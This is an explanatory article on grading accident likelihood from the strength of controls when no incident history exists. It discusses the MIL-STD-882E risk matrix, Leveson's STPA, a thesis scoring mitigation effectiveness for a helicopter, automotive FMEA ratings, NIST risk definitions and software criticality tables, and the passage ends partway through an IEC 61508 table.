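# Grading how likely an event is from the quality of its controls when there is no incident history

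## Why an event with no record still needs a likelihood grade

Engineers who assess risk ask how much harm a possible accident would do and how likely it is. For familiar equipment, they can often estimate the likelihood by counting past failures. A manufacturer that has sold a hundred thousand valves, for example, knows roughly how many stick in a year. This method doesn't work for an event that has never happened. New aircraft, new chemical processes and first missions of their kind have no incidents to count, but someone still has to decide whether they are safe enough to use.

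One way to grade the likelihood of an event with no record is to examine its controls. A control is anything in the design, software, procedures or staffing that prevents an event or stops it from causing harm. A control-based grade is a likelihood level that an assessor assigns from the type and quality of the controls, without counting events. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for grading likelihood this way in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that finds the ways an accident could happen by asking how each control action could be unsafe.

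### The risk matrix and its blank cell

Her proposal changes one column of the risk matrix, which combines likelihood and severity levels into a risk class. She takes her example from MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard whose method American defence programmes must follow.

The method begins with hazards. A hazard is a system state that can, but need not, lead to a loss, such as a helicopter flying too close to the ground or a chemical reaction running out of control. The assessor assigns each hazard one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a monetary loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers harm that makes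 somebody miss at least one working day, and Negligible covers lesser harm.

The assessor then picks a likelihood level, which the standard defines in words. The table gives slightly shortened versions of these definitions for a single item, such as one aircraft, and the risk class that results from each pairing.

| Likelihood level | Meaning over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
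|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | Will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

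A second set of definitions covers a whole fleet and describes a Remote event as one that people can reasonably expect to see. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies when the hazard no longer exists.

Take a hazard that could kill the crew. The severity is Catastrophic, and that much is easy. If the assessor writes Remote, the cell reads Serious. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on how to engineer defence systems, then sends the decision to an official at the level of program executive officer. Had the assessor written Occasional, the risk would be High and only the acquisition executive, a more senior official, could accept it. Had the assessor written Improbable, the risk would be Medium and the program manager could accept it without the formal agreement of the users' representative, which Serious and High risks require. (Those are the titles in the 2020 text;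 a Pentagon memo of November 2025, which Holland & Knight (2025) summarise, eliminates the program executive offices.)

A hazard with no likelihood grade can't be given a risk class. Without a class, nobody has the authority to accept the risk, and the instruction requires acceptance before the program exposes people to it. Grading every hazard without a record as Frequent, to be safe, would make all the potentially fatal ones High, however good their protection, and the matrix would no longer help anyone decide where to spend effort.

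Under the standard, the assessor should preferably choose the row using numerical data on how often the hazard occurs, provided the data are "appropriate and representative", and otherwise use the verbal descriptions. The standard gives no method for telling an Improbable event from a Remote one when neither has happened. A clean record is of limited help, because a rocket with a one-in-twenty chance of exploding on each launch would still get through ten launches unharmed about 60 per cent of the time, and its record would then look the same as a much safer rocket's.

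The standard does, though, tie likelihood to the kind of control in one row, Eliminated. A hazard belongs there only if it has been removed, however much training, warning or protective equipment is in place. Leveson's proposal extends similar reasoning to the other rows.

The standard may change. By October 2024, a working group had identified 62 gaps in it and had not yet recommended whether the department should revise it, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*).

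### Random and systematic failure

Random failures are hardware breakdowns caused by wear or chance, such as a bolt cracking after enough vibration or a capacitor drying out. Nobody can predict which bolt will break next, but a large batch under steady conditions breaks at a steady enough rate to measure. That rate is useful because the next bolt is much like the last.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw in a system's requirements, design or procedures, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. If a thousand machines run the same faulty program and all receive the input that exposes the fault, all thousand will fail. The failure rate therefore depends on how often that input occurs in use, which bench tests of the machine can't show. Engineers also tend to repair a flaw once they find it, so any earlier failure count describes a system that no longer exists. Software that has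 run unchanged for a long time can build up a meaningful record, but a new system has none.

The Department of Defense's standard calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". It rules out historical data as a basis because developers usually write software for one application and its reliability does not behave like that of hardware. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that computers do something unsafe, often exactly what their developers intended, rather than wearing out or stopping at random, and that people recognise the danger only afterwards.

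Her main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor after a maintenance stop when an unforeseen reaction began to produce gas. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst. Until then, every physical safety device had worked as designed. An assessor who knew the exact failure rate of every valve and sensor in the plant would still have missed this path to the explosion.

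The same distinction explains Leveson's objection to an official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The assessors rated the loss of displayed flight information as Catastrophic in severity and Improbable in likelihood. They credited two controls: duplicate hardware and a high level of rigour in software development, meaning a demanding set of analysis and test tasks. Duplicate hardware protects against a unit wearing out, but not against a design error that both units share. Rigorous development makes the code more likely to meet its requirements, but Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, often ones that left something out.

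The Black Hawk assessors were already reasoning from controls, so the dispute is not between people who count events and people who examine controls. The assessors gave credit for controls against random failure and for careful coding, then applied that credit to causes that neither control could address. This account comes from a critic, Leveson, who calls her own evidence from such projects anecdotal. A better method would have to match each control to the cause it is meant to stop.

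### The case against past rates

Leveson argues against relying on historical rates. Organisations usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer acceptable, so the historical record describes systems that differ from the new one in the respects that matter, most often in how much they depend on software. She adds that even when a design stays the same, people come to use it differently, its surroundings change, and systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. A rate that was accurate when measured can therefore mislead ten years later.

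Moerdijk is also an example of drift. Tests had once shown that the catalyst pellets in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but Leveson recounts that nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

But the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion, so there was some history that indicated the hazard. Leveson cannot say whether Moerdijk's analysts had access to it, but an analyst who had read about those incidents would have been better placed than one who dismissed the past on principle. Her 2019 statement that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy" is stronger than her argument supports. She accepts that engineers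 can calculate how redundancy affects identified critical hardware failures. Novelty and drift show that a past rate applies only to the extent that the design, use and surroundings remain the same, which is roughly what the standard already means by "representative".

When an event has no record, the practical danger is that assessors will borrow figures from other records. Historical figures exist for standard components, so assessors tend to focus on component failures and leave out causes for which they have no figures. Leveson compares them to a drunk who looks for his wallet under the streetlight because the light is better there. The result can look like a measured likelihood for the whole event when it covers only the causes that could be measured.

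Unaided judgement, the obvious alternative, also has a weakness when an event has no record. Leveson, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, notes that people treat difficulty in imagining how something could happen as a sign that it will not. With no past case to suggest how the event could happen, an assessor who can think of no plausible cause may judge it highly unlikely or even impossible.

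Leveson defines likelihood as the strength of the potential controls. The assessor first works out the scenarios that could lead to the hazard, including those in which no part breaks, and then asks what could prevent or contain each cause. The simplest version of the grade separates controls that eliminate the hazard from controls that try to detect and mitigate it, and she sketches a four-rank scale as one possible refinement. She admits that the scheme assumes these controls change the likelihood of the hazard, and she offers no measurements to support this. She argues that the assumption is still better than two alternatives. One is to assume that past hardware failure rates will hold in a changed system, while either ignoring every other cause or inventing probabilities for it. The other is to trust in rigorous development in general.

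That defence is reasonable, but a method can be better than invented numbers and still be poor. Leveson's argument from drift also applies to controls, so a grade based on them can go out of date just as a failure rate can. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, the site of the 1984 gas disaster, had many layers of protection. Poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and some, including the refrigeration, were switched off. An assessor working from the list of installed protections could have given the plant a good grade. Leveson accepts that assessment has to continue once a system is in use, and she recommends tracking whether the designers' assumptions about its operation still hold.

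### What a grade may mean

When an assessor studies the controls on a hazard and writes "Remote", the word could stand for a ranking, a probability or a record of work done. Each of these needs different evidence.

The grade ranks this scenario below others with weaker controls, which is enough to decide where the next month of engineering effort should go. Leveson describes a NASA study of future crewed missions in which historical data were of no use because the candidate designs involved things nobody had attempted. Experts judged how well each hazard could be mitigated, and the study ranked hundreds of designs by those judgements instead of by likelihood. A ranking of scenarios would be wrong if those near the bottom caused more accidents than those near the top. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best design is safe enough to fly.

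A grade read as a probability predicts how often the event will happen, to within a broad band. Only this reading fits the standard's matrix, which defines each level by how often an event occurs in the life of an item or a fleet. It is also the hardest reading to justify, because an assessor can know that a design change is a stronger control than a training course without knowing whether the hazard will now occur once in a hundred lifetimes or once in a million. An assessor who goes from "the controls are strong" to "the event is Remote" has assumed a rule for converting control strength into frequency, usually without writing it down.

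The grade may also record only how much work has been done. The Department of Defense's standard contains a second table, for software, that looks much like the risk matrix but sets how much analysis and testing a program must carry out. The standard warns that this table "is not an assessment of risk". An auditor can check a grade of this kind by confirming that the work was done, and an accident would not prove it false. Assessors may be tempted to treat completed work as evidence of a low likelihood, as the Black Hawk assessors did.

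Leveson's more recent wording makes these meanings harder to distinguish. Her theory of accidents defines risk as the power of the controls to enforce safe behaviour and leaves out the probability of failure. If this is only a definition, no run of accidents could show that a grade is wrong. But in 2019 she assumed that strong controls make accidents rarer, and events can count against that claim. Whether a control-based grade can be treated as a ranking, or as a probability, depends on how assessors find the scenarios, rank and combine the controls and convert the result, and on how well such estimates have matched actual accidents. The following sections examine each of these in turn.

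## Listing the ways it could happen and ranking the controls

A control-based grade covers only the causes that somebody has listed. If an assessor lists three ways for a helicopter to hit the ground and finds strong controls against each, a fourth way that nobody thought of has no effect on the grade. The assessor therefore has to start by searching for scenarios.

The official Black Hawk assessment shows how a short list can mislead. The assessors listed one way for the helicopter to lose its rotor blade de-icing system: chafing could damage the auxiliary power unit, which supplies electricity if one of the two main generators fails during de-icing. Leveson describes another way, in which the power unit works but the crew doesn't switch on its generator when a main generator has failed and the blades need de-icing. Assessors who graded only the unit's hardware would not grade this cause,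 and would have no reason to ask whether the cockpit displays make a lost generator obvious.

### From a loss to its causes

*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) sets out the four steps of STPA and applies them to a hypothetical military helicopter that can fly with or without a crew. Gregorian and Yoo were serving US officers who wrote it as a master's thesis under Leveson's supervision, so it extends her method and isn't an independent test of it.

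The analysts first agree which losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft, and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the people and computers that give commands, what each one commands, and what feedback returns. For every command, they ask how it could cause a hazard. The controller might fail to give it, or give it when it is unsafe. The controller might also give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Each answer is an unsafe control action. Finally, the analysts work out why a controller would behave that way, and each explanation is a causal scenario.

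Leveson uses a helicopter's pedals as an example. As the main rotor turns, it pushes the helicopter's body round in the opposite direction. The pilot keeps the nose steady by pressing pedals that adjust the tail rotor. The unsafe control action is that the crew doesn't press the pedals far enough to counter the main rotor, and as a result loses control and hits an obstacle or the ground. In one scenario that could lead to this, the crew doesn't realise the pedals need to be pressed further. Leveson gives five possible reasons for this and suggests how designers could control each.

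| Why the crew doesn't realise | Available control |
|---|---|
| (a) The instruments malfunction in poor visibility and give wrong or insufficient information | Redundant, fault-tolerant instruments |
| (b) The instruments work as intended but don't give the crew enough information to avoid obstacles in poor visibility | Better interface design, which a human factors expert evaluates |
| (c) The crew misunderstands how the flight control system will carry out its inputs, or how the engine will respond | Interface design and training |
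| (d) The crew is confused about which mode the automation is in | Design of the hardware, the software and their interactions, and of the feedback to the crew |
| (e) The feedback from the controls is wrong or insufficient | The same design measures as for mode confusion |

Only one of the five causes, malfunctioning instruments, requires a broken part. Assessors who look for component failures would find that cause, give credit for the spare instruments, and leave the other four causes ungraded.

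The controller in an unsafe control action can also be a computer. In another of Leveson's Black Hawk examples, the flight control computers command a change in the main rotor for too long, which upsets its speed. She lists at least five scenarios for this. In one, the computers receive inaccurate position readings and so don't detect that the rotor has already reached the desired state. A control for that scenario is to have the computers compare the readings with their median to detect a false one.

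It is hard to know when to stop looking for causes. Leveson notes that people often stop once they have found one possible cause, and if that cause isn't convincing, they underestimate the risk from more plausible causes they never reached. Her remedy is to make assessors finish a structured search before they grade anything, though she accepts that no such process can guarantee a complete list. Gregorian and Yoo found 67 scenarios in a single part of their hypothetical helicopter, the loop between the operator and the main software. They add that, in theory, only time and creativity limit how many scenarios analysts can generate.

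Assessors who want a low grade have a reason to stop listing scenarios early, because each added scenario can raise the grade but never lower it. A hazard is at least as likely as its most likely scenario, so if one cause has no effective control, strong controls against the other causes don't make up for it.

Grouping the scenarios can hide a weak one in much the same way. Gregorian and Yoo graded their helicopter twice, once by scenario and once after sorting the 67 scenarios into 39 broader hazards. The combined scores run up to 6, and 14 of the 67 scenarios (21 per cent) scored 3 or less, compared with 5 of the 39 hazards (13 per cent). Two scenarios scored below 3 but none of the hazards did, so a reader of the grouped matrix wouldn't know that the analysts had found scenarios with almost no effective control. Gregorian and Yoo prefer the grouped version because it is easier to read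 and leads directly to safety requirements, but they recognise that it can hide problems that need specific attention.

Leveson describes a case where discarding a list of scenarios may have mattered. Analysts used STPA on the positioning system of a new naval vessel, but the project ignored their work and relied on the official risk assessment. Within two months of entering service, the ship collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident scenario "sounds like" one the analysts had identified. This is a loose match, reported by the person who developed STPA, and it doesn't show how many of the analysts' other scenarios never happened. Still, it suggests that an assessor should have to give a reason for removing a scenario from the list.

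### Four ranks for the controls

With the causes listed, the assessor can ask what stands in the way of each. Leveson suggests four ranks, from strongest to weakest:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The system's design can reduce how often the cause occurs, or control it.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause when it occurs and mitigate it.
4. The only potential controls are training and procedures.

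The ranking follows the safety order of precedence, a rule of thumb that safety engineers already used. Under this rule, designers remove a risk if they can, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on procedures and training only where the other options are impractical. Where the possible harm is severe, they usually need a higher authority's agreement to rely on procedures and training. Removing a cause works even when somebody is tired or a sensor is dirty, but a trained response depends on a person remembering it, perhaps in the dark with several alarms sounding.

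But the order of precedence is advice to designers about what to try first. To use it as a scale of likelihood, an assessor has to assume that higher-ranked controls always prevent more accidents than lower-ranked ones. That is plausible on average but less certain for any given pair of controls, since a thoroughly practised drill might prevent more accidents than a warning light that crews have learned to ignore.

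The pedal example also shows how coarse the ranks are. Leveson doesn't assign ranks to the five causes, but redundant instruments, a better interface and clearer feedback all appear to belong under reduction by design. Training would be a back-up for the crew's misunderstanding of the flight controls. All five causes would then get the same rank, and the engineers couldn't use the scale to decide which to work on first. She concedes that the ranking may be too simple and suggests also estimating, within each rank, how thoroughly a control handles its cause.

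She had already used a finer scheme in the NASA study that ranked designs for future crewed missions. Some designs created hazards of their own, such as nuclear power for the spacecraft and surface rovers. The team listed hazards for each phase of a mission, including launch and landing, along with general ones such as fire, explosion and loss of life support. For each hazard, they judged the worst loss to people, to the mission and to equipment. They dropped environmental damage from the comparison because every design had to meet NASA's planetary protection standards.

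Experts in each field, guided by safety experts, rated the potential effectiveness of a mitigation strategy from 1 to 4 instead of rating likelihood. They also rated the strategy's cost and difficulty as low, medium or high. A computer then used weighted averages to combine the ratings with severity into one figure for each design.

Rating effectiveness separately from cost has a clear advantage over the four ranks because it shows which strong controls nobody is likely to pay for. Cost affects whether a project will install a control, but not how often the accident happens once the control is in place. A figure that combines the two ratings can therefore help a team choose between designs but still be a poor guide to how often any of those designs would fail.

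On a different NASA project, Leveson's team had to judge whether new software tools for air traffic controllers would make an already safe system less safe. They asked, for example, whether a tool would reduce safety margins, make controllers less aware of the traffic, or make an existing protection ineffective. They also asked how much it would change the skills controllers needed to monitor the tool and take over from it. They graded most answers high, medium or low. This is easier than grading a completely new system, because the existing system has a record and the assessor only has to judge how the change affects controls that already work.

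### Turning the ranks into scores

Gregorian and Yoo wanted numbers because the defence officials they interviewed valued concrete, quantifiable methods. They also distrusted probability estimates for new equipment. Their example is the Boeing 787, whose maker predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but which had two battery fires within its first 52,000 hours. They propose redefining risk as the severity of a hazard combined with "the mitigation effectiveness in controlling the hazard", which removes probability from the definition.

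Each control gets a mitigation effectiveness score according to its type. The examples in the table come from the thesis.

| Type of control | Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | ELIM | Design, or a specific combination of other controls, eliminates the cause | A helicopter with two main rotors on the same axis has no tail rotor to lose |
| Reduction through design | 3 | System design reduces or controls the occurrence of the cause | Fuel tanks that can withstand gunfire |
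| Detected with response | 2 | The system detects the cause, and a person or machine must then respond | Engine fire sensors and an extinguisher |
| Training and procedures | 1 | Additional training or procedures mitigate the cause | Emergency practice in a flight simulator |
| None | 0 | No control is possible, or nobody applies one | |

The main division is between controls that act before the cause occurs and controls that react to it. An extinguisher doesn't make engine fires less frequent, so it scores lower than a change that prevents some of them. Gregorian and Yoo dropped the "safety devices" level from the order of precedence because they thought every such device is either a design feature or a way of detecting and responding to a hazard.

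The scale's designers had no measurements to support the equal steps from 1 to 3. They considered wider gaps, such as 1, 5 and 15, and accepted that one type of control might be far more effective than another. They chose equal steps because ordinary users would find them easier, and left the real effectiveness of each type to future research. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean three times the protection of a score of 1. The scores only rank the types of control, so adding them together is a problem.

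A score of 2 covers controls of very different strength. It applies both to a system that detects an engine fire and puts it out automatically and to a car's blind-spot monitor, which lights a lamp near the mirror and beeps if the driver signals a turn towards another vehicle. The monitor works only if the driver notices and holds back, and Gregorian and Yoo observe that it may miss a vehicle, so the driver still has to look. They acknowledge that automatic and manual responses differ, but the score doesn't reflect the difference.

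"Eliminated" matters most of the grades because it removes a scenario from the risk classes altogether, but it is also the one applied least consistently. It fits tail rotor failure on a helicopter that has no tail rotor, but Gregorian and Yoo give the same grade to a scenario in which enemy fire or illness incapacitates the pilot. Their controls are a system that monitors the pilot, an autonomous flight mode and a remote operator. All of these might help, but the monitor has to detect the problem, and either the autonomous mode or the remote link has to work. The Department of Defense's standard reserves its Eliminated row for hazards that no longer exist, and a pilot can still be incapacitated in any crewed aircraft.

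Elsewhere, the thesis grades a navigation system as eliminating the danger of straying into the wrong airspace. The system supplies position data and alerts the operator when a safety threshold is crossed. By the thesis's own definitions, however, an alert that needs a response should score 2.

The grades also differ between two versions of the work. Yoo and Gregorian (2021) presented the same helicopter in *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix*, a workshop talk they gave soon after submitting the thesis. Seven scenarios that the thesis counts as eliminated have lower grades in the slides, four of them one level down and three of them two levels down. The slides give no reason for the change. Since the same two people classed seven of their 67 scenarios as eliminated in one version but not in the other, another team could easily disagree with them by more.

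### How car makers rate prevention

Car makers use a scale that also starts from the type of control but then accounts for how well the control works. It belongs to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a part or a manufacturing step can fail and rate each for severity, occurrence (the counterpart of likelihood) and detection. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced their separate manuals with one handbook, which AIAG (2019) describes as the first international guide to the method. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), includes material from the handbook and revises its own rating criteria.

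The older American ratings for manufacturing used failure rates. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, a failure that occurred at least half the time got the worst rating, 10, and one that occurred no more than once in 1.5 million opportunities got the best, 1. An engineer without data on the process might have to guess. Under the new handbook, the engineer instead bases the rating on what kind of prevention control is in place and how effective it is. Technical controls are built into the machine or the part, while behavioural controls depend on workers following instructions and paying attention.

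A behavioural control can be rated no better than 2 on the ten-point scale. The best rating, 1, requires that the cause be physically unable to produce the failure, as when the shape of two parts makes it impossible to assemble them backwards. This limit is mild compared with the handbook's limit on human inspection, which can be rated no better than 6 on the separate scale for detection.

*Quality Digest* applies the ratings to a factory case recorded by Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese writer on quality control. Workers placed a metal flange in a jig, and a press drilled four holes in it. If the flange sat crookedly, the holes came out in the wrong places, and the only safeguard was the workers' vigilance. The magazine rates both occurrence and detection at about 8, which is poor. The factory then wired the jig so that the drill wouldn't start unless the flange touched all three reference surfaces.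 Shingo reported that mounting errors disappeared after this change.

The wiring improves the detection rating to 2 but leaves occurrence at 8, because workers can still put the flange in crookedly. The priority for action stays high because it depends most on severity, then on occurrence, and least on detection. It would fall only if the factory also prevented crooked placement, for example with plungers that press the flange into position. The magazine's writer chose these ratings and inferred details that aren't in Shingo's book, so the case illustrates the scale but doesn't test it.

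The drilling case also shows that the assessor has to decide which event the likelihood refers to. The factory made badly drilled flanges very rare without making crooked placement any rarer. A helicopter alert works the same way if it prevents the crash but leaves the pilot's mistake as common as before. In Leveson's ranks and the mitigation effectiveness scores, detection counts as a weaker form of protection that still improves the likelihood grade. The car makers count detection separately from likelihood.

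### Likelihood when there is an attacker

Computer security also has to account for an attacker who wants the harm to happen. SP 800-30, the 2002 guide to risk in computer systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore defined likelihood by both the attacker and the controls. Likelihood was High if the attacker was highly motivated and sufficiently capable and the controls were ineffective. It was Medium if the attacker was motivated and capable but the controls might impede the attack. It was Low if the attacker lacked motivation or capability, or if the controls would prevent the attack or at least significantly impede it.

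These definitions need no incident history, but because the definition of Low contains an "or", a system with no protection at all qualifies as Low if nobody currently wants to attack it. That grade looks the same as one based on good controls, and it can quickly become wrong if an attacker takes an interest.

NIST separated the two questions in its 2012 revision. Assessors first judge how likely someone is to start an attack, given the person's capability, intent and choice of target. They then judge how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has begun, given the weaknesses and safeguards in place, and combine the two answers into an overall likelihood on a five-level scale. The revision also gave accidents and errors their own table, because they have no attacker to assess. That table describes each level both in words and by frequency, from less than once in ten years to more than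 a hundred times a year. For an accident without a record, the assessor still has to choose a frequency, or a phrase such as "unlikely", with no incidents to count. Controls still affect the estimate of whether the accident would cause harm.

### One cause on four scales

The scales are easier to compare on a single cause. In the pedal example, one possible cause is that the crew misunderstands how the flight control system will carry out their inputs. Gregorian and Yoo grade a very similar scenario, in which the operator misunderstands the flight controls and doesn't make the necessary inputs at a critical moment. They give training a score of 1 and a system that monitors the aircraft and alerts the operator a score of 2. They also give a 2 to an emergency system that alerts the operator and acts by itself if the operator doesn't respond.

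The table grades the training and the alert separately. The automotive ratings are meant for factory processes and the NIST definitions for computer systems, so applying them to a cockpit stretches both.

| Scale | Training alone | Alert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson's ranks | Fourth and weakest | Third |
| Mitigation effectiveness score | 1 | 2 |
| Automotive occurrence rating | Depends on how effective the training is, but no better than 2 out of 10 | Little or no credit, because the alert counts as detection |
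| NIST's 2002 likelihood | Low, because nobody intends the accident | Low, for the same reason |

Leveson and her students would always rank the alert above the training. On the automotive scale, excellent training could receive an occurrence rating close to the best available, while the alert would not improve that rating, so the order could reverse. An engineering manager who could fund only one of them would then get opposite advice from the two methods.

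The NIST definition gives the strangest result because a pilot who misunderstands the aircraft's controls has no motivation to crash, so a literal reading rates the likelihood Low whether or not any risk controls exist. An assessor who ignored motive and considered only the risk controls would probably choose Medium, but that would change the definition. NIST's 2002 levels suit deliberate attacks and should not be used for honest mistakes.

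How to resolve the conflict between the remaining scales depends on whether the assessor has evidence about quality. If nobody has tested the training or the alert, an outsider can at least check each control's type, which is harder to exaggerate than a claim that the training is "highly effective". But if crews have flown the scenario in a simulator, and most of the trained crews recovered while most of those with only the alert did not, it would be wrong to keep ranking the alert higher because of its type. The assessor should start with a grade based on type and adjust it when there is evidence about quality.

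### Planned controls and poor ones

Even with a good list of scenarios and a sensible scale, an assessor can produce a misleading grade by counting controls that don't yet exist. This mistake is easy to make with this method because Leveson grades potential controls. Early in a project there is no finished design to examine, and she uses the grade to decide where to focus effort. At that stage, the grade for a cause describes how well engineers could control it if they tried, and it applies to the actual aircraft only after they have built the control.

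Gregorian and Yoo state that their matrices show the best case, in which the project adopts every control they recommend, and they count 30 of the 67 scenarios as eliminated on that basis. They instruct users to score only the controls that a project actually applies, since money or other limits may rule some out. Every scenario starts in the lowest row, "least effective", before any controls are applied. A manager who saw only the finished matrix could wrongly conclude that the helicopter was already safe, even though the project might not have adopted all the recommended controls.

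The automotive procedure has a partial safeguard. Its final step, which VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) marks as new, is to document the measures implemented and assess how effective they were. AIAG (2020) makes clear in its corrections to the English handbook that if a team decides to take no action, the risk remains and the priority doesn't fall. Teams using any control-based grade could easily record the present grade beside the grade that would apply once the planned controls are in place, with a name and a date for each planned control.

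A control can also be installed and still work badly. Gregorian and Yoo write that the quality of controls matters more than their quantity, but they score a control mostly by its type. An alert that catches nearly every fault and one that catches half of them both score 2. They ask for training to be robust before it earns its single point, and they point out that a confusing checklist could lead pilots to miss a step. But the only way to mark down that checklist on their scale is to give it no credit.

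Choosing a control's type also leaves room for generous grading. In a scenario where the operator gets poor feedback from the flight controls, Gregorian and Yoo score a well-designed set of sound, light and touch alerts at 3, as a reduction through design. In the same scenario, they score a system that monitors the aircraft's condition and alerts the operator at 2. The distinction is defensible, because better displays might prevent the misunderstanding. But an engineer who wanted a better grade could redescribe many alerts as improvements to the interface.

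Gregorian and Yoo held 23 interviews with people who work on defence programmes, including safety engineers, managers and contractors. Interviewees described risk work done to satisfy a requirement, with briefings meant to "make the boss happy", and some had seen colleagues downgrade risks that might anger a senior manager. Gregorian and Yoo recommend that different people judge how far a control reduces severity and how effective it is. Under their rule, though, the people who devise a control still score its effectiveness, and that score replaces likelihood. An outside assessor would be a better choice, particularly one who can see the control working as well as read its description.

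## Grading software and human controls

Engineers can calculate the benefit of a second sensor. If two sensors each fail independently on one demand in a thousand, both fail on about one demand in a million. A second copy of a program gives no such benefit, because it has the same flaws as the first. In 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, carried two identical navigation units running the same program. The program came from the earlier Ariane 4 and couldn't handle a value that the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced. Although the hardware in both units was working, the backup unit shut down, the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket swerved and broke up.

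People are difficult to grade for a different reason: no single failure rate describes them. An operator may almost never make a certain mistake with a clear display and an hour to think, but make it often with a confusing display and thirty seconds. A second person who checks the work may be reading the same faulty display, or may simply trust the operator. Assessors therefore need some other basis for the grade.

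### One function through the military tables

For software, the Department of Defense's standard replaces likelihood with the software's degree of control over hazardous equipment. The assessor places each software function in one of five control categories, then combines that category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
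|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
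| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on the information to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no further analysis or testing.

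In the earlier example of the Black Hawk's rotor blade de-icing, a software function might display the caution that prompts the crew to switch on the back-up generator when a main one fails. The function would be in category 2 because the crew must act on the caution immediately. Ice on the blades could kill everyone on board, so the severity would be Catastrophic. The index would therefore be 1, and the program would have to do all of the analysis and testing.

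If the designers gave the crew several independent warnings of a lost generator, the function could move to category 3 and index 2, and nobody would have to analyse its code. An engineer might also argue that the caution is only helpful, since a competent crew would notice the lost generator anyway. That would put the function in category 4, with an index of 3. The amount of work therefore depends on an assumption about how the crew will behave.

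If the program leaves any index 1 task undone, the assessor must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that a senior official can accept a High risk. For unfinished tasks at index 2, 3 or 4, the default is Serious, Medium or Low, respectively. These ratings apply even if nobody has found a fault in the code. When there is no incident history, it's sensible to count missing evidence against the software, because otherwise a program could get a better rating by not looking for faults.

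Finishing the tasks doesn't guarantee that the risk is low. A non-mandatory appendix to the standard suggests how to grade the risk from a defect found in analysis or testing. The risk is High if the defect can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical accident, or if it leaves no independent interlock (a device that physically blocks an unsafe action) to prevent one. The risk is Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

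This is in effect a control-based grade, and the de-icing function shows two problems with it. If testers find a defect that sometimes suppresses the caution, the crew might still notice the generator's failure from another instrument. One human action would then remain, which makes the risk Serious, but no interlock would remain, which also fits the description of High. The wording doesn't settle which grade applies, and the grade determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. The standard also counts a pilot's glance at a gauge the same as an automatic interlock, even though it ranks engineered devices above warnings and training.

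These tables remain in use, with local changes. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a U.S. Air Force supplement for one of its test complexes, keeps the five categories but treats a Serious risk as High. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on combining the standard with one from the car industry, criticises the military standard for barely defining which mitigation strategies suit each level of risk.

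### Targets with numbers attached

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, starts with a numerical target. It mainly concerns safety functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an automatic shutdown. The measure for such a function is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The University of Edinburgh lecture slides *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) set out the four safety integrity levels (SILs).

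| Level | Failures allowed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
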